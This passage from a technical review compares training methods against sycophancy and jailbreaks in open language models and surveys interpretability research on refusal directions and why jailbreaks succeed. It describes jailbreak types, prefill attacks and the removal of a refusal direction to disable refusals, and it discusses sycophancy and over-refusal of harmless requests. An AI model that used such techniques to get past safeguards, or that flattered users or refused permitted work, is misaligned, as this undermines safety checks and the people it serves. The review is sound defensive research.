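Here y_t is the token at position t, y_<t is everything the model has written before it, and π_T is the frozen copy. Suppose the model begins to comply with a wrapped harmful request, and it gave the first token of its response a probability of 0.5. The frozen copy, which is given the bare request, assigns that token a probability of only 0.01. Then δ is ln(0.5 / 0.01), or about 3.9, and training makes the token less likely. If the frozen copy assigns a token a higher probability than the model does, δ is negative and training makes the token more likely. The sum of δ over a response, averaged over many responses, gives the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's behaviour on the wrapped request departs from the frozen copy's behaviour on the bare one.

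For sycophancy, Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-30B and gpt-oss-20b on 14,222 pairs of exam questions. On average, the untrained models chose the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time. BCT lowered this rate to 11.2% and OPCT to 8.1%. BRR, which leaves out mistakes the models would have made anyway, fell from an average of 9.7% to 5.5% with BCT and 2.4% with OPCT. OPCT removed about three quarters of the suggestion's effect, although the models still chose the user's wrong answer about half as often as before training.

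For jailbreaks, they trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b on 100 harmful requests. The wrappers came from PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. On 100 new requests with the same kind of wrapper, BCT lowered ASR from 32–38% to 0–4%, and OPCT lowered it to 0–1%. The difference between the two methods is too small to favour either.

Han and colleagues' trained attackers nearly always beat the untrained models, but OPCT resisted them better than BCT on both Qwen3 models. With up to 40 attempts per request, the attackers succeeded against BCT on 16.9% of requests for Qwen3-4B, 12.0% for Qwen3-8B and none for gpt-oss-20b. Against OPCT, they succeeded on 0%, 1.2% and 0%, respectively. The paper's summaries give several conflicting averages for BCT; the average of these per-model results is 9.6%.

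BCT's perfect score on gpt-oss-20b came with severe damage to other abilities. After jailbreak training, the model's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 6.8% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 62.6% to 3.5% on a test of graduate-level science. Han and colleagues also found that it refused far more harmless requests. The model may resist jailbreaks because it can't answer anything competently, rather than because it learned to ignore wrappers. OPCT kept gpt-oss-20b at 88.4% on MATH-500, but Qwen3-8B fell from 80.8% to 59.2%, about as far as with BCT.

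### Weak results for BCT in five models

Gautam and colleagues compared the methods on two Gemma 3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models. The sycophancy column below shows the average BRR on held-out prompts after training as a share of its value before training, so lower is better.

| Method | Sycophancy: BRR after / before | Jailbreaks: average ClearHarm ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.00 | 0.35 |
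| BCT | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| ACT | 0.04 | Unclear |
| MLPCT | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| AttCT | 0.019 | 0.27 |

Matching internal quantities almost eliminated sycophancy on this measure, while BCT removed only about a fifth of it. On a collection of opinion questions from Anthropic, all four methods left most of the sycophancy in place. A model with no sycophancy would agree with the user half the time, but the average rate of agreement was 90% before training and 78% to 84% afterwards.

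Only AttCT lowered the average ASR on jailbreaks, and it didn't help every model. It roughly halved ClearHarm ASR on the two Gemma models, from 0.51 to 0.23 and from 0.49 to 0.24. The reductions on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B were small and could be noise in a test of 100 prompts. On Qwen3-4B, ASR rose from 0.06 to 0.27, and it rose similarly on two other test sets. That model already refused almost everything, so it had little room to improve, and the filter left only 65 requests to train it on.

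Gautam and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about whether they tested ACT on jailbreaks. The caption to its detailed jailbreak results says they didn't, but a summary table lists three jailbreak scores for ACT, all identical to BCT's, and another table lists general knowledge scores for models trained with ACT against jailbreaks. The identical scores may be a copying error. Either way, they can't confirm Irpan and colleagues' finding that ACT is weaker than BCT on jailbreaks.

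### Why the BCT results conflict

Irpan and colleagues and Gautam and colleagues both trained Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 27B. In Irpan's runs, BCT removed most of the successful ClearHarm jailbreaks, whereas in Gautam's runs the attack success rate rose from 0.51 to 0.61 on the 4B model and from 0.49 to 0.51 on the 27B model. BCT also did little to reduce sycophancy in Gautam's runs. A special difficulty with jailbreaks wouldn't explain that, which suggests that the results conflict because the two groups trained their models differently.

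The jailbreak runs differed in several ways, and Han's set-up is a useful third case. LoRA, listed in the table, trains small added matrices and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. A higher rank means larger matrices.

| | Irpan and colleagues | Gautam and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 830–1,330 pairs | 65–175 requests, with up to four wrappers each | 100 requests, one wrapper each |
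| What training changed | Attention weights | LoRA, rank 8 | LoRA, rank 32 |
| Length of BCT training | One pass through the data | 500 updates | 5–9 passes, roughly 60–110 updates |
| BCT learning rate | Best of several | Not stated | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

Gautam and colleagues had much less data than Irpan and colleagues, but that can't fully explain why their BCT runs failed. Han and colleagues had no more data than Gautam and colleagues, also used LoRA and made fewer updates, yet their BCT runs stopped nearly all the fixed attacks. Familiar wrappers probably made that test easier, but Gautam and colleagues' runs also failed on held-out requests from WildJailbreak, the source of their training data, where average ASR rose from 0.23 to 0.25.

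The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, may be part of the answer. Sukratii's *MLP-CT Sycophancy Checkpoints* lists a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for Gautam and colleagues' MLPCT runs, less than a tenth of the rate Han and colleagues used for BCT against jailbreaks. If Gautam and colleagues' BCT runs used the same low rate, each update would have changed the model very little, although the larger number of updates would have partly compensated. Irpan and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for every method. Gautam and colleagues describe searches only for MLPCT and AttCT, so their BCT runs may have used settings that suited the other methods better.

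Gautam's results are therefore weak evidence that BCT can't reduce jailbreaks. But they show how much a method's apparent success can depend on the training set-up, which is a problem for any argument that compares one method's success on two failures.

### What unequal success implies

BCT and OPCT can reduce both failures under suitable conditions, but in the experiments above, researchers trained each model on examples of the same failure they then measured. The results therefore support only the claim that the two failures can be described in the same way, not that they share a mechanism.

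In Gemma 3 4B, ACT matched BCT on sycophancy but fell far behind it on jailbreaks, which should not have happened if both failures came from one identical fault. Similarly, MLPCT greatly reduced sycophancy in all five of Gautam and colleagues' models but didn't lower ClearHarm ASR in any of them.

Direct preference optimization, which Irpan and colleagues tested as a comparison, produced the largest gap between effects on the two failures. They marked the model's response to the clean prompt as better than its response to the wrapped prompt. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, this cut ClearHarm ASR from 67.8% to 3.5% but made the model more sycophantic, lowering the share of wrong suggestions it avoided from 86.0% to 73.0%.

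Each of these gaps has a possible explanation that doesn't require separate faults. The filter ensured that every preference pair for jailbreaks contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer. Irpan and colleagues describe no such filter for sycophancy, and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most suggestions from the start, so many of its sycophancy pairs may have marked one correct answer as worse than another. MLPCT had 4,000 training prompts for sycophancy but at most 175 harmful requests for jailbreaks.

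The position of the cue affects how much ACT can match. In Irpan and colleagues' example of a sycophancy prompt, the opinion comes first, so ACT can match activations across the entire question. Some of their jailbreaks put text after the request, which leaves ACT little to match. The length of the reply could also matter, because ACT doesn't train the reply. An exam question needs only one correct choice, but a model that resists a jailbreak has to keep withholding harmful details throughout its reply.

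These explanations weaken the case for separate faults but don't eliminate it. If both failures came from one identical fault, the same method should produce similar results on each. Irpan and colleagues' ACT results don't fit that pattern in three of their five models, unless the form of the prompts accounts for the gap. A cleaner comparison would place both kinds of cue before the request, use equal numbers of examples and train with the same settings. If ACT still worked much better on sycophancy than on jailbreaks, differences in the data would no longer be a good explanation.

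## Training against one failure and testing the other

If one internal fault makes a model both sycophantic and easy to jailbreak, repairing it with sycophancy examples should also make jailbreaks less effective. This is a harder test than training against each failure separately, because a model trained only on exam questions with wrong suggested answers can't get better at refusing harmful requests by recognising familiar examples. Its refusals could still improve because of the extra training itself, so the comparison needs controls.

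### Controls for a transfer test

Fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data can change both failures. Gautam and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B on 1,868 ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. The model then refused 65% of ClearHarm jailbreaks, up from 49%, and resisted 74% of wrong user suggestions on multiple-choice questions, up from 65%. If the training data had been about sycophancy, these gains would have looked like transfer. Some of the sycophancy gain came only from formatting, because on the 200 questions that the model answered without written reasoning, the number of replies with no readable answer fell from 26 to 3.

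A transfer experiment needs a second copy of the model that gets the same amount of training on unrelated data. Only the difference between the two copies counts as transfer.

The training also has to reduce the failure it targets. If anti-sycophancy training leaves a model as sycophantic as before, its failure to reduce jailbreaks is no evidence against a shared mechanism. A null result on jailbreaks is informative only if the same method can reduce them when trained on jailbreak examples. Otherwise the method may be bad at preventing jailbreaks.

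Testing for transfer also requires more than one model and more than one training run. AttCT halved the attack success rate on Gemma 3 27B but raised it on Qwen3-4B, so a transfer result from either model alone could mislead. Researchers should repeat the training with different random seeds. They should also include harmless requests in the test, because a model that refuses everything has a low attack success rate too.

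### Transfer from one bias to others

Chua and colleagues met most of these conditions in 2024, but only for errors on questions where a wrong answer can be suggested. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on prompts in which a user suggests an answer, then tested it on eight other biases and on new sets of questions. As a control, they trained the model on its own answers to prompts with no suggested answer, using the same number of tokens. They averaged the results over eight fine-tuning runs.

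The table shows the BRR before training, then the BRR after each kind of training as a share of that value.

| Bias | BRR before | After control training | After BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| An earlier example has a wrong label | 36% | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| A black square marks the wrong option | 52% | 0.66 | 0.41 |
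| An irrelevant fact mentions one option | 14% | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Earlier examples reward judging a bet by its outcome | 34% | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| The model must explain a wrong answer inserted as its own | 33% | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| The prompt argues for a wrong option | 67% | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| The order of two options changes | 51% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Average of the eight untrained biases | 43% | 0.88 | 0.63 |

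On average, BCT lowered the BRR on untrained biases by 16 percentage points, from 43% to 27%. The control lowered it to 38%, so about 5 of those points came from further training on the model's own answers. The control matters most for the black squares, where it removed 34% of the bias without showing the model any misleading cues, compared with 59% for BCT.

The remaining transfer is real but limited. BCT did no better than the control when the only change was the order of the options. Chua and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompt contains no added text for the model to learn to ignore. They also rewrote each question in ten ways and measured the entropy of the model's answers, which is 0 bits if the answer never changes. Entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after either BCT or the control. GPT-4 scored 0.76 bits, so there was room to improve.

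The model had therefore mostly learned to resist explicit text that favours one option, rather than to ignore irrelevant features of a prompt in general. This makes transfer to jailbreaks hard to predict, because although many jailbreaks add explicit text, that text doesn't point to a wrong option.

Transfer also depended on varied training data. When Chua and colleagues trained on 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion, the average BRR on the untrained biases fell to 0.63 of its original value. When they used only one wording, it fell to 0.80. Training on a narrow set of cues may therefore not transfer even between closely related failures.

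### The cross-failure results for Gemma 3 27B

Gautam and colleagues tested transfer between sycophancy and jailbreaks directly. They measured three trained versions of Gemma 3 27B on four failures, including frustration and susceptibility to prefill attacks. In the frustration test, a user rejects every answer for 20 turns, and Gemma's replies start to resemble distress. A judge model scores each reply from 0 to 10, and the table gives the average. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply to make it continue with harmful content. The prefill score is the compliance rate when those words are supplied minus the rate when they are not. Lower is better in every column, and the table keeps Gautam and colleagues' labels.

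| Training | Sycophancy (BRR after / before) | ClearHarm ASR | Frustration | Prefill attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy, with MLPCT | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks, with BCT | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration, with BCT | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

At face value, training against jailbreaks reduced the model's sycophancy by 58%, while training against sycophancy barely reduced its susceptibility to jailbreaks. Gautam and colleagues' workshop abstract calls the transfer between failures "striking" only in certain cases.

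The change in ASR from 0.49 to 0.47 is far too small to count as transfer. If each rate comes from 100 prompts, as in the group's other jailbreak tests, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.49 × 0.51 / 100 + 0.47 × 0.53 / 100) ≈ 0.07

The observed fall of 0.02 (2 points) is less than a third of one standard error. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 16 points to a rise of about 12, so the test can't rule out a moderate benefit.

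MLPCT was also a poor choice for this direction of the test, because it hadn't lowered this model's ClearHarm ASR even with jailbreak examples. So the lack of improvement with sycophancy data doesn't show that sycophancy and jailbreak susceptibility are separate.

### A probable sign error

The most striking result in the table is the ASR of 0.87 after frustration training. Gautam and colleagues argue that the training transferred in a harmful way, because a model that has learned to stay calm and keep engaging with a hostile user will also keep engaging with a dangerous request.

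The paper's appendix reports the opposite result. It gives 0.49 and 0.87 as the shares of ClearHarm jailbreaks that the model *refused* before and after frustration training, on 179 prompts. In an earlier blog post, *gemma gets help mitigating frustration and self deletion*, Shah also reports a rise in refusals from 49% to 87% and welcomes it. An ASR of 0.87 and a refusal rate of 0.87 can't both be right for the same test. The two measures would have been easy to confuse, because the model refused about half of the attacks before the training, so its ASR and refusal rate were almost equal.

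The appendix is more credible because it also gives the sample size and compares the result with training on ordinary instructions. If it is right, frustration training lowered the ASR to about 0.13 and prevented more jailbreaks than the BCT run that used jailbreak examples.

The appendix also includes a control for the effect of unrelated training, which the cross-failure table lacks. The next table compares the copy trained on ordinary instructions with four copies trained on frustration data. The BRR in this table is an average over eight kinds of bias, so its starting value differs from the one in the group's main sycophancy results.

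| Training of Gemma 3 27B | ClearHarm jailbreaks refused | Wrong suggestions resisted | BRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 65.0% | 30.9% |
| Ordinary instructions | 65% | 74.0% | 30.7% |
| Frustration, with BCT | 87% | 70.8% | 33.0% |
| Frustration, with ACT | 34% | 65.3% | about 34% |
| Frustration, with AttCT | 39% | 65.3% | about 34% |
| Frustration, with MLPCT | 36% | 66.8% | about 34% |

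These copies refused between 34% and 87% of jailbreaks but were about equally sycophantic as measured by the BRR, which varied by only about 4 points. This is better evidence against a strong shared component than anything in the cross-failure table. However, the 87% could partly reflect a general readiness to refuse, which a test with only harmful requests can't detect. Training could also have changed how the model refuses without changing a component that makes it susceptible to both failures.

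### Mixed units in the sycophancy column

The sycophancy column's heading describes a ratio, but the 0.04 for MLPCT seems to be a raw BRR. In the group's detailed results, sycophancy training with MLPCT lowered this model's BRR from 0.267 to 0.039. The ratio would be 0.039 / 0.267, or about 0.15. Either way, MLPCT removed most of the sycophancy it was trained to reduce.

The figure for jailbreak training matters more, because the main positive result for transfer depends on whether 0.42 is a ratio or a raw rate. If it is a ratio, jailbreak training lowered the BRR from 0.267 to about 0.11. If it is a raw rate on the same test, the BRR rose from 0.267 to 0.42 and the model became considerably more sycophantic. Gautam and colleagues discuss it as a ratio, and they may well be right.

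A ratio of 0.42 would also be surprisingly low, because it would mean that jailbreak examples reduced sycophancy more than sycophancy examples did. When the group used BCT on sycophancy examples, the same model's BRR fell only to 0.177, a ratio of 0.66. Shah reports another BCT run on sycophancy data that lowered the average BRR by 5.4 points from 30.9%, a ratio of about 0.83. A higher learning rate in the jailbreak run could explain the larger reduction, but it would make the run's failure to reduce jailbreaks harder to explain.

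The 0.94 for frustration training looks like yet another measure. The appendix shows the BRR rising from 30.9% to 33.0%, a ratio of 1.07. But the model also agreed with users on 94.3% of Anthropic's opinion questions after this training, up from 90.7%. Whichever measure the 0.94 represents, frustration training didn't make the model less sycophantic.

### Does transfer depend on needing the same correction?

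Gautam and colleagues conclude that training against one failure also reduces another when both need the same correction, but can make the other worse when they need opposite corrections. They argue that in both sycophancy and jailbreaks, a confident but misleading context pushes the model to follow the wrong directive, so learning to resist it in one setting should help in the other.

The controls give this idea some support. Neither training on ordinary instructions nor training on frustration data lowered the BRR. If jailbreak training really cut it to 0.42 of its original value, the cause was probably something in the jailbreak examples rather than fine-tuning in general.

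But that training didn't work on jailbreaks. It left ClearHarm ASR almost unchanged, and on two other test sets ASR went from 0.34 to 0.33 and from 0.29 to 0.37. Without any clear improvement on jailbreaks, it is hard to argue that the model learned to resist them and carried that over to sycophancy. The model may have learned something useful only for multiple-choice questions, or the sycophancy score may be wrong.

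The evidence that training against one failure can worsen another is no stronger. The reported rise in ASR after frustration training was probably a fall. Gautam and colleagues' other example is that sycophancy training with MLPCT raised the frustration score from 4.50 to 5.91. But MLPCT also raised it to 5.87 when the training examples came from the frustration test itself, so the method may cause the rise regardless of the data. Similarly, BCT lowered the frustration score with both jailbreak data (to 0.81) and frustration data (to 0.54). The cross-failure table pairs each kind of training data with only one method, so it can't separate the effect of the data from that of the method.

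The prefill results are also ambiguous. All three trained copies scored lower (0.34, 0.34 and 0.40) than the 0.52 reported for the untrained model. Even the copy trained on frustration did, which suggests a general effect of fine-tuning. But in the group's main prefill experiment, which used different prompts, the untrained Gemma 3 27B scored 0.36 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.52. If 0.36 is the right baseline here too, training hardly changed the scores.

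Shah's broader explanation is that sycophancy, jailbreaks and frustration all involve pressure that pushes a model away from its usual assistant persona. Training on one kind of pressure would then teach the model to keep that persona under others. The rise in jailbreak refusals fits this explanation, but the sycophancy results don't. After frustration training, the BRR rose by 14.4 points on prompts containing an argument for a wrong answer. Shah suggests that the model had learned to engage with other points of view when it should have pushed back.

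In their blog post about the paper, Gautam, Shah and colleagues say they "cherry-picked" the strongest method for each failure before testing transfer, and don't yet understand the results well. But the strongest method against jailbreaks on this model was AttCT, not BCT. With sycophancy examples, AttCT also lowered the BRR from 0.267 to 0.008. That makes it the obvious method to test in both directions, but the cross-failure table doesn't include it.

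### Steering one failure and measuring the other

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering models towards sycophancy generally made jailbreak attacks succeed more often, as we would expect if the two failures shared a mechanism. However, steering towards coordination with other AI systems, which has no obvious connection to refusal, made the attacks succeed less often. The effect of steering on jailbreaks therefore didn't consistently follow from the behaviour the models were steered towards.

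Steering with an unrelated direction is a useful control, just as training on unrelated data is. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that a sycophancy direction raised the average attack success rate (ASR) of Qwen2.5-7B, but so did a direction that mainly makes answers shorter. The paper's modified steering method preserved or strengthened the intended behaviours while lowering ASR, often below the unsteered model's. At least in this model, steering can therefore increase sycophancy without making jailbreaks more effective.

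The closest steering experiment to anti-sycophancy training uses preventative steering, which adds the direction for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning so that the weights don't have to learn the trait from the data. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tests this on two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Steering against sycophancy suppressed the trait, but the result for safety was close to null. Safety scores changed only modestly, and in every model at least one benchmark improved while another got worse.

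Preventative steering against hallucination, by contrast, sharply lowered ASR on all three models. This may be partly because the hallucination data itself weakened refusal and the steering prevented that. Even so, the results don't suggest that sycophancy is especially closely linked to jailbreaks.

There is some evidence of transfer in the other direction. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports that suppressing refusal worsened sycophancy on average across three models, along with results on a measure of user retention. It also reports that steering in general had its largest side effects on social behaviours. Suppressing refusal may therefore disturb several social behaviours instead of acting on something that only refusal and sycophancy share.

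### How to read transfer in one direction only

A shared component doesn't guarantee transfer in both directions. Suppose a model's sycophancy depends on c + a and its jailbreak susceptibility on c + b, where c is the strength of a shared component and a and b are separate influences. Training on sycophancy examples can succeed by lowering c, which also helps against jailbreaks, or by lowering a, which doesn't. Jailbreak training can likewise lower c or b. If jailbreak training lowers c while sycophancy training lowers a, jailbreak training will also reduce sycophancy, but sycophancy training won't reduce jailbreak susceptibility.

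So a null result in one direction doesn't rule out a shared component, though it does show that the training worked some other way. Null results in both directions are stronger evidence against a shared component if several methods produce them and each method reduces either failure when applied to it directly. A positive result in one direction, if it holds up under the controls, shows that one kind of training can correct both failures, but not that they had the same cause.

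The asymmetry in Gautam and colleagues' table doesn't yet need an explanation of this kind. One direction used BCT and the other used MLPCT. The BCT run failed on its own target, and MLPCT didn't reduce this model's jailbreaks with any data the group tried. A fairer experiment would train separate copies of Gemma 3 27B with AttCT on sycophancy, on jailbreaks and on unrelated prompts, then measure both failures in every copy. It would need about 380 independent test prompts per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in attack success rate from 0.49 to 0.39. That is nearly four times as many as the group used in its main jailbreak tests.

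## What happens inside a model when a jailbreak succeeds

A jailbreak could succeed in at least three ways. The model might fail to detect that the request is harmful, or it might detect the harm and comply anyway. The text around the request might also draw the model's attention away from it. Of the three, this is the closest to what a general sensitivity to irrelevant text would look like inside the model. Researchers have looked for all three by measuring and changing activations in open models.

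### The refusal direction

The standard way to find a refusal direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. These tokens belong to the chat template, the fixed text that marks whose turn it is. For each layer and token position, they computed

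r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

This produces many candidates. The researchers used another 32 prompts of each kind to choose the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, with little other effect on behaviour.

Removing a direction means subtracting the part of each activation that lies along it:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x)

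Here x is the activation and r̂ is r rescaled to length 1. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with a harmful mean of (4, 5) and a harmless mean of (1, 1). Then r is the difference, (3, 4), and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (2, 1) has a component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along r̂. Subtracting 2r̂ leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r̂. Arditi and colleagues removed this component at every layer and token position. To add the direction, they added r to the activations at the layer it came from.

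Researchers tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but removing the direction associated with refusal sharply reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. When asked about the benefits of yoga, one model replied that the information could be dangerous.

Editing the weights to remove the refusal direction permanently had little effect on most tests of knowledge and reasoning, but it consistently lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Arditi and colleagues point out that this test includes misinformation and conspiracy theories, topics close to what models refuse, so the drop may not reflect a link between refusal and truthfulness. They also warn that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that it might represent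 harm or danger instead.

### More than one direction

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation that also trains networks, to search for directions that control refusal without affecting answers to harmless prompts. Removing these directions caused a drop in TruthfulQA scores that was on average 40% smaller than with the standard method, so part of the standard method's drop came from an imprecise direction.

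They also found cones of refusal directions, with up to five dimensions, in every model family they tested. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few basis directions in which no weight is negative. All the directions in these cones influence refusal, but less reliably as the number of dimensions grows.

Two perpendicular directions can still belong to one mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of a perpendicular pair, the other became weaker in later layers. They then searched for directions that stayed equally strong when the others were removed, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these independent directions stopped more refusals, and removing four or more worked better than removing the standard direction. This is good evidence for several mechanisms, although the search used the same target replies for every direction, which may have limited how much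 the directions could differ.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including responses to unsafe requests, incomplete questions and tasks the model can't perform. The directions for different kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often.

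Removing the directions had a different result. On a mixed set of prompts that Gemma 2 9B normally refused, removing a direction computed from a single category eliminated between 0% and 14% of refusals, while removing one computed from all 11 categories eliminated 81%. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 14% to 39% and 70%. Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that are each active only occasionally, and found a core set of features common to many kinds of refusal, plus others specific to a topic or style.

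Adding a direction can therefore cause refusals even if that direction isn't the main reason the model normally refuses. For the same reason, an overlap between sycophancy and one refusal direction wouldn't show that sycophancy overlaps with refusal as a whole.

### Recognising harm without refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the refusal direction represents harm. They had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests without the template tokens that follow the instruction, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens. So they compared activations at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the whole prompt.

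When the model wrongly answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction were close to those for harmful requests it refused. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to those for harmless requests it answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. Activations at the end of the instruction therefore seem to reflect whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the prompt seem to reflect whether the model will refuse.

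Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the first position. In slides about the work, they report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between this direction and the refusal direction in Llama 2. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed another test to tell the two apart. They described a harmless request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

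A reader of the researchers' blog post objected that answering "No" to a question isn't a refusal, and the researchers agreed that the refusal direction may only trigger words with a refusing meaning. This makes it less clear what the refusal direction represents, but the harmfulness direction still changed the model's stated judgement. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar effect, in which a harm direction reversed 33% of judgements in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B.

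*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found the same separation in a multilingual model. The signal distinguishing harmful from harmless requests peaked in the middle layers. The change that accompanied refusal grew much larger in later layers and was nearly perpendicular to the harm signal throughout.

*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass each token through the same layers several times. When one of these models made only two passes, a probe detected harm as well as usual, but the measure of refusal fell to 78% of its usual level. With one pass, harm detection stayed at 96% and refusal fell to 16%, but performance on ordinary tasks also fell to 40%, so the two-pass result is the cleaner comparison.

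Harmfulness directions read at the end of the instruction may partly track how the examples end, if harmful and harmless ones tend to end differently. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that in 71 of 75 training runs, the identity of the instruction's last token explained how strongly a prompt registered along such a direction. This concern applies less to Zhao and colleagues' question about harm, because that question tests how the direction affects the model's answer.

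### Different jailbreaks disrupt different steps

Jailbroken models sometimes still represent the request as harmful. Across the jailbreaks Zhao and colleagues tested, the refusal signal was weak overall, but the harm signal stayed strong for some. They built a classifier from the harm activations and tested it on persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2. Using Qwen2's own activations, it identified 75% of these prompts as harmful, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content.

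*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of successful jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B. It measured harm and refusal signals in a late layer, first as the model read the prompt and then as it wrote the reply.

| Jailbreak type | Harm signal, reading | Refusal signal, reading | Both signals, writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewriting the request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
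| Hiding the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

Persona framing seems to work even when the model detects the harm, whereas hiding a request in code seems to prevent detection. This fits Wei and colleagues' distinction between competing objectives and mismatched generalization, since a persona encourages compliance and code takes the request outside what safety training covered.

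Rewriting is harder to classify. The rewritten prompts came from PAIR, the method behind the film version of the phishing request. A rewrite can make the text itself look less harmful, so a weak harm signal may partly be an accurate reading of a milder prompt. The refusal signal was present, yet the attacks succeeded, so in this case at least, activity along the refusal direction wasn't enough to produce a refusal. Chua, Wu and colleagues summarise successful attacks as suppressing refusal before the reply begins, but their result for rewriting doesn't fit that description.

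They argue that the model recognises harmful content as it writes, too late to change course. That may be right, but they defined the writing-stage harm direction as the difference in activations between harmful and harmless replies, so a harmful reply should score highly on it almost by definition. The measurement shows that the activations distinguish the two kinds of text, but not that the model judges its reply to be harmful.

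The position of the wrapper complicates these comparisons too. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) measured how similar the activations of Vicuna 13B, an older open model, were to a harmfulness direction over the course of a direct harmful request. The similarity was low at the start of the request and rose rapidly towards the end. If a wrapper adds text after the request, a measurement at the end of the combined instruction reflects that text as well as the request.

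### Does the wrapper draw attention away from the request?

Gautam and colleagues directly tested the distraction explanation, which they call "wrapper leakage". In this explanation, tokens in the request attend too much to the wrapper, and this pushes the model to comply. If jailbreaks work this way, attention should shift more when the model complies than when it refuses.

Gautam and colleagues combined each of 200 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a public collection, with four types of jailbreak wrapper, which used personas, a pretend special mode or academic role-play. As controls, they used two benign wrappers, one direct and one polite. They ran the prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and a language model judged whether each reply complied, refused or made no sense. For each model, they kept only the requests it refused without a wrapper, which left 198 for Qwen, 130 for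 Llama and 32 for Mistral.

They then compared complying and non-complying runs layer by layer, using several measures:

- how much the wrapper changed the queries, keys and values, the vectors from which attention heads compute where to attend and what to copy
- how much attention the request's tokens paid to the wrapper compared with the request itself
- how widely each head spread its attention
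- how much attention went to the first token of the prompt or to nearby tokens.

The harmful wrappers drew attention away from the request, but by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused. Wrappers of every type caused large changes in the queries, keys and values, and these changes were also nearly identical for both outcomes. None of the measures reliably separated compliance from refusal in any of the three models.

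This is strong evidence against a simple version of the distraction explanation, in which a wrapper succeeds by capturing enough attention. It's weaker evidence against distraction in a few important attention heads, because Gautam and colleagues largely report averages for whole layers. The main attention measure also can't detect distraction by text added after the request, because tokens in the request can attend only to text that comes before them.

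### The same prompt with different outcomes

Some requests may be easier to refuse than others, which could hide an effect of attention. Gautam and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with a single harmful prompt in one persona wrapper. They generated 100 replies each from Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B, choosing words with some randomness so that the same prompt could lead to either compliance or refusal.

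Researchers trained probes on activations at the first, third, fifth and tenth tokens of the reply to predict whether the model would comply. They scored the probes by area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a probe ranks a random complying reply above a random refusing one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The probes did well on Llama, especially in late layers, and on Gemma, especially in early and middle layers. They did much worse on Mistral, but its replies were too unevenly split between complying and refusing for a fair test.

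Gautam and colleagues take this as a sign that the outcome depends more on the model's wider internal representations than on attention to the wrapper. But the prompt was identical in all 100 runs, so each model's activations while processing it were too. The runs could diverge only once the model had generated different words. A probe on the first few tokens of the response may be detecting the opening words of a refusal, so its success doesn't show why the model generated them.

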